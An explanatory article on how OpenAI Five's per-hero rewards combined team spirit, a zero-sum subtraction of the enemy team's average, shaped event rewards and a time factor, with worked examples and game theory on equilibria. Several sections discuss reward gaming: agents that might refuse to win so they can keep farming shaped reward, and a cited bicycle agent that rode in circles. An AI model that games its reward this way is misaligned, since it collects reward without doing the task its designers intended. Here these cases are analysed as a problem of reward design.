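# Team spirit and zero-sum rewards in OpenAI Five

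## What was OpenAI Five, and how did it learn?

OpenAI Five was a team of five neural-network players that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2. The training code set the two sides against each other by subtracting the enemy team's average reward from each player's reward. A number between 0 and 1, called team spirit, determined how much of a player's own reward the code replaced with its team's average. OpenAI raised that number as training went on.

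OpenAI Five dates from 2018 and 2019. It beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, and OpenAI retired it from competition that same week (OpenAI, 2019). *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by its builders Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), gives the fullest account of the system. To understand what team spirit and zero-sum rewards did, a reader needs to know some of the game's rules and a few ideas about how a program learns from reward.

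### The game

Dota 2 is a video game released in 2013 by Valve, an American games company. Two teams of five play on a square map with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one character, called a hero, with its own abilities. Each base contains a building called the ancient, and the first team to destroy the other's wins, usually after about 45 minutes.

It takes that long because defensive towers guard the way and the heroes start out weak. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases, and small computer-controlled fighters called creeps constantly march along them and attack whatever they meet. Heroes grow stronger by collecting gold, which buys items, and experience, which raises their level and improves their abilities. They earn both by killing enemy creeps and heroes. A hero that runs out of health dies and returns to the game after a delay.

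Some of this wealth can go to only one player. According to the Dota 2 Wiki, a creep's gold goes to whoever lands the final blow, called the last hit, while nearby heroes split its experience. Two teammates in one lane therefore compete for last hits. A player can also kill a creep on their own side before an enemy does. This is called a deny, and much of its value comes from what the enemy fails to gain. (Valve has changed the exact shares over the years.) So even in ordinary play, some moves reduce what an ally earns and others are meant mainly to hold back an enemy, and the reward has to put a value on both.

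OpenAI Five played a restricted version of the game. It could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and a few items that let one player control several units were off limits. Hand-written scripts, not the neural network, decided which items a hero bought and in what order it improved its abilities. The scripts also decided which heroes paid for items that serve the whole team, such as the wards that reveal hidden parts of the map. They chose the heroes predicted to end up poorest, because the poorest heroes usually buy these items in human play. The network therefore did not learn this form of generosity, which matters when judging how generous the heroes were.

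### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. It chooses actions using its policy, a function that takes everything observed so far and returns a probability for each possible action. OpenAI Five's policy was a neural network with about 159 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It made a decision on every fourth frame of the game, or 7.5 times a second. Each time, it took in roughly 16,000 values describing the state of the game and picked one of 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. It made about 20,000 decisions in a full game.

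Training aims to maximize the sum of all future rewards, but it discounts distant ones. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, a reward that arrives k decisions from now is multiplied by γ^k. In the post that announced the system, OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training, and translated the two values into half-lives of 46 seconds and five minutes. This change strongly affects whether self-sacrifice is worthwhile. Suppose a hero can give something up now to gain 2 points in five minutes. With the longer half-life, the gain counts as 1 point today, so the sacrifice is worthwhile if the hero gives up less than that. With the shorter half-life, the same gain counts as about 0.02 points, so almost no sacrifice is worthwhile.

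Berner and colleagues measure the same thing as a horizon,

H = T / (1 − γ),

where T is the 0.133 seconds of game time between decisions. OpenAI Five's horizon grew from one minute to 14 over its training. In a separate test they took an agent with a horizon of three minutes and went on training it with longer ones. Its win rate rose, with diminishing returns, up to the longest horizons they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes.

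Even with a long horizon, the learning algorithm still has to determine which decisions to reinforce when a team wins after 20,000 decisions by each of five heroes. Researchers call this the problem of credit assignment, and OpenAI addressed it mainly with a shaped reward. In addition to the reward for winning, the designers gave points for intermediate events that human players generally regard as good, such as gaining gold or destroying a tower. These points arrive soon after the actions that led to them, which makes it much easier for the algorithm to identify the actions to reinforce.

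Reward shaping helps identify when a useful action happened, but it helps less with identifying which hero was responsible. If a hero is rewarded for a teammate's good play, the algorithm may reinforce whatever that hero happened to be doing at the time, but if the hero gets nothing for a teammate's success, it has no incentive to help. Team spirit sets the balance between these two problems.

OpenAI used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that predates the project, to update the network based on rewards. As well as choosing an action, the network estimates the reward still to come. PPO compares this estimate with what then happened. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and those that turned out worse less likely, and it limits how far a single update can move the policy. The comparison is noisy because luck and nine other heroes also affect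 the outcome. OpenAI dealt with the noise partly by averaging each update over many timesteps of play, nearly three million at the peak.

### One network on both sides

Five replicas of the same network, with the same parameters, controlled the five heroes. Each replica had its own memory of the game so far. Dota 2 shares vision across a team, so the replicas received almost the same observations, with minor exceptions such as the distance from each unit to the replica's own hero. An extra input indicating which hero each replica controlled made them act differently.

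In the 2018 version, the heroes had no explicit way to communicate. In the final version, one step in the network pooled a quarter of the processed observations across the five replicas, so that each replica could respond to the few things only another had observed. Berner and colleagues did not test whether the differences between the replicas' inputs mattered, and suggest that these differences may have been unnecessary.

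This sharing changes what it means to call a hero selfish. When team spirit was low, OpenAI was training a single policy rather than five rivals with separate characters. That policy learned from all five heroes' experience how to earn reward for whichever hero it was controlling. When one hero took gold from an ally, the policy learned from the experience of both the hero who gained the gold and the ally who lost it.

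OpenAI Five learned by self-play, with the same network usually controlling the enemy team too. It started from random parameters and had no recordings of human games to imitate. According to OpenAI, the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map in the first games, but after several days they were using basic human strategies. By April 2019 the system had played about 45,000 years' worth of Dota.

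In 80% of the training games the latest version of the policy played against itself. In the other 20% it played against an older version, as a guard against what the builders call strategy collapse, where an agent learns only the narrow set of tricks that beats its immediate predecessor and forgets how to handle anything else. The code favoured older versions that were still hard to beat. Every past version i had a quality score q_i, and the code drew it as an opponent with a probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i). If the current policy won, the score fell:

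q_i ← q_i − 0.01 / (N·p_i),

where N is the number of past versions in the pool. If the old version won, its score stayed where it was. Dividing by p_i makes up for the fact that a rarely drawn opponent has fewer games in which to lose points. Versions that the current policy could beat easily thus dropped out of the rotation, and those that still caused trouble stayed in.

Throughout training, the same policy controlled every hero on a team. It also controlled the enemy team, except in a fifth of the games, when an older version did. Because the policy had never played with humans or any other teammates trained differently, OpenAI was surprised that it could later play alongside people.

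### Measuring skill

When both sides improve together, the win rate in self-play doesn't measure progress. OpenAI therefore rated its agents with TrueSkill, which computes a skill level from match results. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* compares it to the Elo system in chess. The team assembled 83 reference agents, mostly earlier versions of OpenAI Five, and fixed their ratings by having them play each other. It then rated each new version from the results of 750 games against reference agents of similar strength.

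On this scale, random play scores 0, and a gap of about 8.3 points means the stronger agent wins about 80% of the time. A scripted bot that could defeat beginners but not amateurs scored about 105. The version that beat the world champions scored 254, about thirty 8.3-point gaps above random play. Berner and colleagues also trained a small-scale agent only on wins and losses. It reached 155, well above the scripted bot, but needed far more experience to get there than an agent with shaped reward.

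TrueSkill figures make OpenAI Five's progress look somewhat steeper than it was, because Valve kept changing the game and OpenAI rated every version of the system on the newest edition, which puts older versions at a disadvantage. Ratings also vary by chance. Four training runs with identical settings differed by about 2 points, so a gap of that size between two experiments is weak evidence of a real difference.

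### The record against people

By June 2018 an early model had won all its games against teams of OpenAI employees, audience members and Valve employees. It had also won two of its first three games against each of two stronger teams, one amateur and one semi-professional. On 5 August its successor won two of three games against a team of commentators and former professionals, according to OpenAI (2018), losing the third after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it. Later that month it lost both its matches against better opponents at The International, the game's annual world championship, one to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and one to a group of Chinese stars. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) describes both matches as close for the first 20 to 35 minutes.

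Between October 2018 and February 2019, the system won all ten of its private games against three professional teams. On 13 April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. The games lasted 38 and 21 minutes.

OpenAI attributed the turnaround since The International to eight times as much training compute. OpenAI Five already used both reward devices in June 2018, so it had them in its defeats as well as its victories, and the win over OG is not by itself evidence that either device helped. Showing that a device helped requires experiments that change only that device.

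From 18 to 21 April, anyone could play the system online in what OpenAI called the Arena. It played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times, and one team accounted for ten of those losses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). Berner and colleagues counted a game as a win whenever the humans abandoned it, which happened in 3,140 of the 7,215 wins. Without those games the record is 4,075 wins out of 4,117, or about 99.0%. People often quit when they were losing, sometimes as soon as they had seen which heroes each side had, so excluding these games probably understates the system's record slightly. The 99.4% does not include the 35,466 games in which people played with the bots as teammates.

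In May 2019 OpenAI began a second full training run, called Rerun, from scratch with the final code. Rerun followed a simpler schedule for team spirit and eventually won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

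## How was each hero's reward calculated?

At every timestep, OpenAI's code calculated a reward for each of the ten heroes in four steps. It gave the heroes points for events in the game, reduced those points according to how late in the game they came, mixed each hero's points with its team's average, and subtracted the enemy team's average. The steps are simple arithmetic, so a reader can work out what a given event was worth to each hero.

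### Points for events

A hero's raw reward, written ρ, is what it earns from game events before any sharing or subtraction. OpenAI's team chose the events and their weights at the start of the project, based on what its members knew about Dota 2. Berner and colleagues write that they made only minor tweaks when the game changed, and that their initial choice worked fairly well. These are the main weights in their paper:

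| Event | Points | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Damage to the enemy ancient, from full health to none | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on its position | Team |
| Taking the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Team |
| Losing the courier, which carries items to the heroes | −2 | Team |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | Solo |
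| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | Solo |
| Change in own health, from none to full | 2 | Solo |
| Change in own mana, the energy that abilities use up | 0.75 | Solo |
| Dying | −1 | Solo |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |
| Last hit on a creep | −0.16 | Solo |
| Deny | 0.15 | Solo |

"Solo" points go only to the hero involved. "Team" points go in full to all five heroes, so a win adds 5 to each hero's raw reward and 25 to the team's total. The full list also includes a few smaller entries, such as a bonus for spending gold. During training, the code assigned each hero to certain lanes and deducted 0.15 points for every second the hero spent outside them.

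Killing an enemy hero has a negative weight because the killer also collects a lot of gold and experience, which already add many points to the reward. OpenAI used the negative weight to reduce the total, but a kill still earns a good deal of reward overall.

The points for health follow a curve. Health at a fraction x of the maximum has the value (x + 1 − (1 − x)^4)/2, which the code multiplies by 2. A hero loses about 0.56 points when dropping from full health to half and about 1.44 when dropping from half to zero, so damage matters most when the hero is close to death. For buildings, two-thirds of the points arrive gradually as the building loses health, and the last third arrives when it is destroyed.

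Only the ratios between these numbers matter, because the training code divides rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation. The penalty for a death, for example, is about as large as the reward for gaining 167 gold.

Berner and colleagues modelled the shaped reward loosely on potential-based shaping, which gives every position in the game a score and rewards a player for the change in that score. Leaving a position and returning to it therefore earns nothing overall. Under certain conditions, adding this kind of reward is guaranteed not to change which policy is best. Berner and colleagues warn that the guarantee does not hold for their reward. A hero keeps its points for gaining gold even if it later loses the gold, and a team that loses the game keeps the reward it earned during play. The policy that collects the most reward may therefore not be the one that wins most often.

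### The time factor

A hero that struggles to kill one weak creep at the start can often kill many with a single stroke by the end, so the late game produces far more points than the early game. According to Berner and colleagues, the learning process would then focus on the late game and neglect the opening. To prevent this, the code multiplies each raw reward by a factor that depends on T, the time since the game began:

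ρ_i ← ρ_i × 0.6^(T / 10 minutes).

The factor is 1 at the start, 0.6 after ten minutes, 0.36 after twenty and about 0.1 after 45. It halves roughly every 13.6 minutes.

The reward for winning or losing does not shrink as the game goes on. If a kill is worth 2 points at the start of a game, a win is worth 5 points, or two and a half kills. After 45 minutes, the same kill is worth about 0.2 points, so a win is worth about 25 kills.

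The time factor depends only on the game clock, unlike the discount factor γ. A tower that falls at minute 30 is worth about a fifth of its listed points, even for a decision the hero makes one second earlier.

### Sharing within the team

Let τ stand for team spirit and A for the average raw reward of the five heroes on hero i's team. The shared reward is then

(1 − τ)·ρ_i + τ·A.

At τ = 0, each hero receives only its own reward. At τ = 1, all five heroes receive the average of their rewards. OpenAI Five started training at τ = 0.3 and finished at τ = 1.

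Sharing doesn't change the team's total reward. If one hero earns a Solo reward of c and its teammates earn nothing, the team average is c/5. The hero that earned the reward receives (1 − 4τ/5)·c, and each of the other four receives τ·c/5. These five rewards add up to c for any value of τ.

This step doesn't change team rewards. When all five heroes earn c, the average is also c, so each hero's reward is (1 − τ)·c + τ·c = c. Each hero therefore gets the full 5 points for a win at every level of team spirit.

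Raising team spirit makes a hero's reward depend more on its allies, and it also makes the hero's own gold count for less relative to destroying buildings and winning. Destroying one of the outermost towers is worth 2.25 points to every hero on the team. At τ = 0, a hero would have to collect 375 gold to earn the same reward. At τ = 1, it would have to collect 1,875 gold, because it receives only a fifth of the points for its own gold.

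### Subtracting the enemy average

In the last step, the code takes the enemy team's average raw reward, B, away from each hero's reward. (The reasons for doing this in a game that only one team can win come in the next section.) The complete formula is

r_i = (1 − τ)·ρ_i + τ·A − B.

It makes no difference whether the code shares first or subtracts first. Sharing leaves the enemy team's average at B, so if sharing comes first, the code still subtracts B. If subtraction comes first, every hero on the team has B less than before, and so does the team average. Sharing then gives

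(1 − τ)·(ρ_i − B) + τ·(A − B) = (1 − τ)·ρ_i + τ·A − B,

which is the same result. The code does have to calculate both teams' averages before it subtracts either of them. Otherwise the second team would lose an average that the first subtraction had already altered.

To see that the ten rewards sum to zero, start with one team. Its five raw rewards add up to 5A, so its final rewards add up to

(1 − τ)·5A + τ·5A − 5B = 5(A − B).

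The same calculation for the other team gives 5(B − A), and the two totals cancel. Neither total depends on team spirit, so they would cancel even if the two teams had different values of τ.

The subtraction cancels points that both teams earn at the same rate, leaving only the lead of one team over the other. Fandom's *Experience points*, a page from a player-written guide to a later version of the game, lists 21,400 experience as the requirement for level 20. That much experience would earn a hero about 43 points before the time factor, far more than the 5 points for winning. But if the enemy heroes gain experience equally fast, those points cancel on average.

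Two heroes on opposite teams can still both gain at their teammates' expense. Suppose one hero on each team earns 1 raw point and the other eight earn nothing, so both team averages are 0.2. With team spirit τ = 0, the two earners each receive 0.8 and each of their teammates loses 0.2. In general, each earner gains 0.8·(1 − τ), which shrinks as τ rises and reaches zero at τ = 1. The game is a two-team zero-sum game only at τ = 1, where teammates have identical rewards and one team's gain is exactly the other's loss.

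### The weights on allies and enemies

The formula can also be written as a weighted sum of all ten heroes' raw rewards. Hero i's own raw reward has weight 1 − 4τ/5, which is the sum of 1 − τ from its direct term and τ/5 from the team average. Each teammate's raw reward appears only in the team average, with weight τ/5, and each enemy's appears only in B, with weight −1/5.

| Team spirit (τ) | Own raw reward | Each teammate's | Each enemy's |
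|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The last column never changes. OpenAI raised team spirit (τ) gradually, but the subtraction of the other team's rewards had no such parameter, so it applied at full strength from the first step of training. Raising τ only moved weight from a hero's own rewards to those of its four teammates. The weights on a hero's own team always add up to 1, and the weights on the enemy team always add up to −1.

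A hero at the start of training thus had a much larger stake in what happened to its enemies than in what happened to its allies. At τ = 0.3, one point lost by an enemy raised its reward by 0.2, while one point gained by a teammate raised it by only 0.06. The two became equal in size only at τ = 1. (A later section works out what a hero would give up for an ally or to hurt an enemy under these weights.)

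Berner and colleagues describe τ = 0 as "every hero for themselves", with each hero rewarded only for its own actions. That is accurate only for the sharing step. The code also subtracts the enemy team's average reward, so even an unshared reward depends on what the five enemies earn, and a hero's reward can rise when a teammate harms an enemy.

### One kill, worked through

The following example uses made-up round numbers. A hero kills an enemy with no ally nearby, and gains 300 gold and 400 experience. The experience is realistic for a level-5 victim, which is worth between about 329 and 417 according to Fandom. The killer's raw reward is

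300 × 0.006 + 400 × 0.002 − 0.6 = 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 2.0.

The victim gets −1 for dying, and the other eight heroes get nothing. The killer's team therefore averages 0.4 and the victim's team −0.2. To keep the numbers simple, the example leaves out the time factor and any changes in health and mana.

| | τ = 0 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killer | 2.2 | 1.72 | 0.6 |
| Each of the killer's teammates | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
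| Victim | −1.4 | −1.16 | −0.6 |
| Each of the victim's teammates | −0.4 | −0.46 | −0.6 |

In the middle column, the killer keeps 70% of its 2.0 points (1.4) and adds 30% of the team average (0.12). Subtracting the enemy average of −0.2 adds another 0.2, for a total of 1.72. A teammate that took no part gets only the 0.12 and the 0.2, or 0.32.

In every column, the killer's team gains 3 points in total and the victim's team loses 3. Before the subtraction, the ten raw rewards added up to 1 because the killer gains more from a kill than the victim loses. The subtraction removes that surplus. Team spirit affects only how each team's gain or loss is divided among its heroes.

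Even at τ = 0, the killer's teammates receive 0.2 each. All of it comes from the victim's loss, since at that setting they have no share in the killer's gold and experience. The victim's teammates have no share in the victim's loss, but they lose 0.4 each because the killer's gains count against them.

If one teammate had been standing nearby, the game would have split the experience evenly between the two heroes. The killer's raw reward would fall to 1.6 and the teammate's would rise to 0.4, leaving the team average at 0.4. At τ = 0, the teammate's presence would reduce the killer's final reward from 2.2 to 1.8. At τ = 1, all five heroes would still get 0.6, regardless of who collected the experience.

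At ten minutes, the time factor would multiply every number in the table by 0.6. It applies equally to all ten heroes, so it changes how much the kill matters but not how the points are split among them.

### Differences between the published versions

OpenAI had already published a list of weights in June 2018, when it announced the system. The formulas for sharing and subtraction were the same as in the later paper, so the weights on allies and enemies above apply to both versions. Some event weights differ, though a few of these differences are only in notation.

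In the 2018 version, for example, a team held points for each of its standing buildings and lost them as the building took damage. An outermost tower at full health was worth 0.75 × (1 + 2) = 2.25 points to each defender. When it fell, the subtraction turned each defender's loss of 2.25 points into an equal gain for each attacker, the same outcome as giving each attacker 2.25 points directly. The penalty for leaving an assigned lane was 0.02 in 2018 and 0.15 per second in the paper. The two are identical if the 2018 penalty applied at each of the 7.5 decisions a hero made per second, since 0.02 × 7.5 = 0.15.

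The reward for winning is listed as 2.5 in 2018 and 5 in the paper, but here too the totals agree. In 2018, destroying the enemy ancient earned 5 points for the damage, 2.5 for its fall and 2.5 for winning, a total of 10. The paper lists 5 points for the damage and 5 for winning, which also makes 10.

The two versions reduce those 10 points differently over time. In 2018 the time factor applied to all rewards, including the one for winning, so by the end of a 45-minute game the 10 points would have shrunk to about 1. In the paper's version, the 5 points for winning stay intact and only the 5 for damage shrink, which leaves about 5.5. If both descriptions are accurate, a win after 45 minutes was worth about five and a half times as much in the later version, relative to the other rewards available at that moment.

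The weight for a last hit is +0.16 in 2018 and −0.16 in the paper. Berner and colleagues explain the negative sign in the same way as for hero kills, and write that it brings the total reward for a last hit down to about 0.4. The gold and experience that creeps give do not settle which sign is right. Esports Tales' *Dota 2 7.20 update*, which covers the version of the game released in late 2018, gives a denying player's 20% share of an ordinary melee creep's gold as 7 to 8, which implies 35 to 40 for the whole creep. The gaming site bo3.gg lists 34 to 39. With the 57 experience points that Fandom lists, such a creep adds about 0.34 to the reward before the last-hit weight is included. Including it gives a total of about 0.18 with the paper's weight or 0.50 with the 2018 weight. Neither is very close to 0.4, but creeps become more valuable as the game goes on, so the paper's figure may describe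 a creep from later in the game.

The sign matters for team spirit because teammates in the same lane compete for last hits. A hero with no team spirit would gain nearly three times as much from taking an early melee creep that an ally could have had if the sign were positive rather than negative. Berner and colleagues may have changed the sign during the project. Their list of changes to the system leaves out minor adjustments to the reward weights, so it might not include this one. One of the two versions may also contain a misprint.

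A change in the game may explain why the weight for a deny fell from 0.2 to 0.15. According to Esports Tales, version 7.20 began giving gold to the player who denies a creep. For a melee creep, that gold is worth about 0.05 points, which matches the drop in the weight.

For at least part of the project, a bug also gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25, according to OpenAI's June 2018 post. The version of the system that beat amateur teams had trained with this bug.

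## Why subtract the enemy's reward in a game with one winner?

Only one team can win a game of Dota 2, so subtracting the enemy's reward may look redundant. For the reward for winning, it nearly is. If a team wins with probability p, each of its heroes can expect 5p points for winning, and each enemy hero can expect 5(1 − p). Subtracting the enemy's figure gives

5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5,

which is highest when p is highest, just like 5p. The subtraction therefore leaves the best policy as it was. (Discounting makes one difference. Without the subtraction, a team that is certain to lose gets 0 for losing, no matter when. With it, the team gets −5 and gains by putting off the loss. At OpenAI Five's final horizon of 14 minutes, a delay of ten minutes roughly halves the cost.)

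Subtracting the enemy's reward matters because most of the reward came from events other than winning. Berner and colleagues justify it by saying that the game is zero-sum, so everything that benefits one team hurts the other. That is true of a team's chance of winning but not of gold or experience, because both teams can kill creeps without fighting each other, and all ten heroes earn reward for it.

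### Points without a fight

As a made-up example of how much this could matter, suppose every hero gains 400 gold and 400 experience a minute, which is worth 3.2 points a minute before the time factor. With the time factor applied, each hero earns about 56 points over a 45-minute game, or about eleven times the reward for winning.

Suppose one team gets a chance to end the game at minute 20. Winning then would give each of its heroes about 6.8 points: 5 for the win and 1.8 for the damage to the enemy ancient. Continuing to farm (the players' word for collecting gold and experience from creeps) would give each hero about 9.4 points, even after discounting at the 14-minute horizon. The team would therefore get more reward by refusing to win if the enemy's reward were not subtracted. Subtracting it cancels the reward for farming as long as the enemy farms equally fast, while the win is still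 worth 6.8.

OpenAI gave two reasons in 2018 for subtracting the enemy team's reward. The first, stated in its announcement, was "to prevent the agents from finding positive-sum situations", in which both teams gain.

A small example shows how the subtraction does this. Two teams each choose whether to farm or attack, and they earn the following raw rewards, with Team 1's listed first:

| | Team 2 farms | Team 2 attacks |
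|---|---|---|
| Team 1 farms | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Team 1 attacks | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both teams farm, both earn a good income. If one attacks while the other farms, the attacker loses a little of its own income and ruins the enemy's. If both attack, neither earns much.

The usual way to predict play in such a game is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, 2014). Mutual farming is an equilibrium here, because a team that switched to attacking would get 3 instead of 4. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because a team that switched to farming would get 0 instead of 1. Both teams prefer mutual farming, since each gets 4 from it and only 1 from mutual attack.

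Subtracting the other team's reward changes the table to this:

| | Team 2 farms | Team 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 farms | 0, 0 | −3, 3 |
| Team 1 attacks | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

Attacking is now better by 3 points whatever the other team does, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium. If both teams farm, each still collects 4 raw points, but subtracting the other team's 4 leaves each with a reward of zero.

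The example leaves out the reward for winning, which also gives teams a reason to attack. Suppose attacking a farming enemy raises a team's chance of winning by x. Because a win is worth 5 points, this adds 5x to the 3 points the team already gets for attacking, so mutual farming remains an equilibrium in raw rewards only if 5x is less than 1, or x is less than 20 percentage points. If the end of the game is far enough away for discounting to halve the value of a win, the limit rises to 40 percentage points. A large enough reward for winning would therefore also stop mutual farming from being an equilibrium, but discounting shrinks that reward most for decisions early in a long game.

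Lu and colleagues also point out that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same expected payoff, whereas the equilibria of other games can differ. In the first table, the two equilibria are worth 4 points and 1 point to each team. Once the payoffs sum to zero, no equilibrium can be better for both sides than another, so the teams have nothing to gain from settling on a particular one. (This treats each team as a single player. As the previous section showed, opposing heroes can still both gain at their teammates' expense when team spirit is below 1.)

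### The same policy on both sides

Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high without agreeing to. Two Dota teams could likewise avoid fighting each other without communicating, and self-play makes this easier.

If the enemy in the first table farms in a fraction q of games, farming earns a team 4q on average, and attacking earns 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Farming therefore earns more when q is above one half. The learning algorithm reinforces whichever action earns more against the enemy's current play, without predicting how that play will change.

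In self-play, the enemy is the same network. If that network farms in 60% of its games, farming earns more than attacking, so the algorithm reinforces it. The enemy then also farms more often, which makes farming even more attractive, and this continues until neither side attacks. If the network farms in 40% of its games, the same process leads to constant fighting. The outcome depends on how the network plays at the start.

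The start of training probably favours farming. OpenAI Five began with random play, and a hero is much more likely to kill a weak creep by accident than to take part in an organized attack. The games against older versions would not necessarily change that. Even if every older version always attacked, four games in five would be against the current version. If that version always farmed, the enemy would be farming in 80% of games, well above the 50% above which farming is the better choice.

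With the subtraction, attacking earns 3 points more than farming for any value of q, so it no longer matters how the network plays at the start.

All this is inferred from the rewards. Berner and colleagues report no run in which the two teams made peace. They report that early in training, OpenAI Five preferred large group fights to building up resources, and fell far behind when opponents avoided those fights. We would expect this if the subtraction encouraged attacking. But this agent was trained with the subtraction from the beginning, so we can't tell from its behaviour how it would have played otherwise.

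### Rewarding prevention

OpenAI's second reason was that whenever the designers rewarded an event, such as destroying a tower, the subtraction automatically gave the other team a comparable signal for preventing it.

Under the paper's reward weights, the attackers earn points when a tower falls, but the defenders' raw reward doesn't change. Subtracting the enemy's reward means that each defender loses 2.25 points, before the time factor, when one of their team's outermost towers falls. Otherwise, defending a tower would be rewarded only indirectly, by protecting the defenders' later income and their chance of winning.

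A successful defence produces no event, so the defenders get no points for it at that moment. The training signal comes from the network's estimate of future reward. Suppose that estimate reflects an 80% chance that the tower will fall, and so includes an expected loss of 0.8 × 2.25 = 1.8 points. If the heroes drive the attackers off for good, the outcome is 1.8 points better than expected, and PPO makes the actions that led to it more likely.

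The same goes for gold. A hero that keeps an enemy from collecting 500 gold lowers that enemy's raw reward by 3 points and raises the reward of every hero on its own team by 0.6. The designers therefore didn't have to write separate rules for guarding towers or chasing enemies away from creeps. But teammates who did nothing to help also get the 0.6, which makes credit assignment harder (the next section discusses this noise).

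### When extra rewards are safe

An agent may find a way to collect shaped rewards without doing the task, as the peaceful teams in the example do. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a well-known case from 1998. An agent being trained to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal rode in circles because it could keep collecting the extra reward that way.

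Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Let Φ(s) be any score that depends only on the state s of the environment. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer may add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping, with Φ as the potential.

It is safe because the extra rewards cancel over a whole game. For a game that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total is

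[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and so does every later term. If the potential is zero at the end of the game, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. The added reward therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

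Their proof covers a single agent. With several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so the question becomes whether the extra rewards change the Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping doesn't change them. They hold the policies of all the other agents fixed, which leaves one agent with an ordinary single-agent problem, so shaping doesn't change that agent's best reply. Since this is true of every agent, any set of policies that was an equilibrium before shaping is still one afterwards, no matter how many of the agents receive the shaping.

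Devlin and Kudenko add that shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach, because it affects what they try first and therefore what they all experience. They showed that it has the same effect as giving the agents different initial estimates of how good each state is. In the first Farm/Attack table, potential-based shaping would preserve both equilibria but could lead the teams to one instead of the other.

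Lu and colleagues proved the converse for games with several players. An added reward that does not have the potential-based form may change the equilibria in some games, though not necessarily in every game.

These guarantees don't cover OpenAI's reward, because heroes never give back the points they earned for gold. OpenAI also rewarded the plain increase in a hero's score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without multiplying the new score by γ as the formula requires. The difference at each step is tiny, (1 − γ)Φ(s′), but it adds up. A hero that stayed at full health indefinitely, with a score of 2, would accumulate 2 extra points after discounting.

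OpenAI needed the subtraction because its shaping rewarded heroes for farming and never took the points back. With exact potential-based shaping, the potential has to return to zero at the end of the game, so each hero would lose the points it had gained for gold and experience. Two teams that farmed all game would then gain nothing over two teams that fought, even without the subtraction. The subtraction would also have been harmless, since the difference between two potential-based rewards is itself potential-based.

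### Training on wins alone

Designers can avoid the problem altogether by giving no intermediate rewards. Berner and colleagues trained a small-scale agent only on wins and losses. It had a rating of 155 and, to their surprise, consistently beat their hand-written bot.

To make this work, they had to lengthen the horizon from three minutes to an hour. With the three-minute horizon, a win 45 minutes away is worth about 0.0000003 of its full value at the start of the game, so the opening moves would receive almost no signal. With the one-hour horizon, it is worth about 0.47 of its full value. This run therefore differed from the shaped run in both reward and horizon, but all other settings were the same.

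The agent learned much more slowly and also played differently. Berner and colleagues watched its games and concluded that it was less effective at the beginning but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. That fits the reward it received, since late decisions are closer to the result and easier to connect with it.

OpenAI had seen a similar pattern in its earlier system for one-on-one Dota. When trained only on wins and losses, that system learned about ten times more slowly than with shaped reward and stalled for a while midway. It reached a rating of 70, about semi-professional level, while the best version with shaped reward reached 90. (That scale is separate from the one for five-player teams.) A single result at the end of a long game is a weak signal even for one player. The one-on-one agent had no teammates, so confusion about which hero deserved the reward can't have caused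 the slowdown.

A reward given only for winning is already the same for all five teammates, so averaging it across the team, as team spirit does, changes nothing. One team's win is also the other's loss, so subtracting the enemy's reward changes only the reward's scale and, through discounting, the value of delaying the end of the game. OpenAI needed both team spirit and the subtraction because it used shaped rewards, which go to individual heroes and which both teams can earn at once. The agent trained on wins alone learned to coordinate its fights without a team spirit setting.

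### Limits of the subtraction

Subtracting the enemy's reward makes a hero's reward depend on its team's lead, but a team can come out ahead in points and still lose the game. Suppose a team builds up an advantage of 3,000 gold per hero around minute 15. With the time factor, this earns each of its heroes about 8.4 points. If the enemy makes up the difference around minute 45, each hero loses only about 1.8 of those points, because the time factor has shrunk by then. Each hero on the first team keeps about 6.6 points from gold, which is more than the 5 points it loses if the enemy then wins.

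*ARMS* (2026) proves that Nash equilibria stay the same if each agent's new reward ranks all possible courses of play in the same order as the old one. The proof holds the other agents' policies fixed and assumes an environment without chance. It does not cover OpenAI's reward, which fails the ranking condition even with the subtraction, because a team can score higher in a game it led for a long time and lost than in one it narrowly won.

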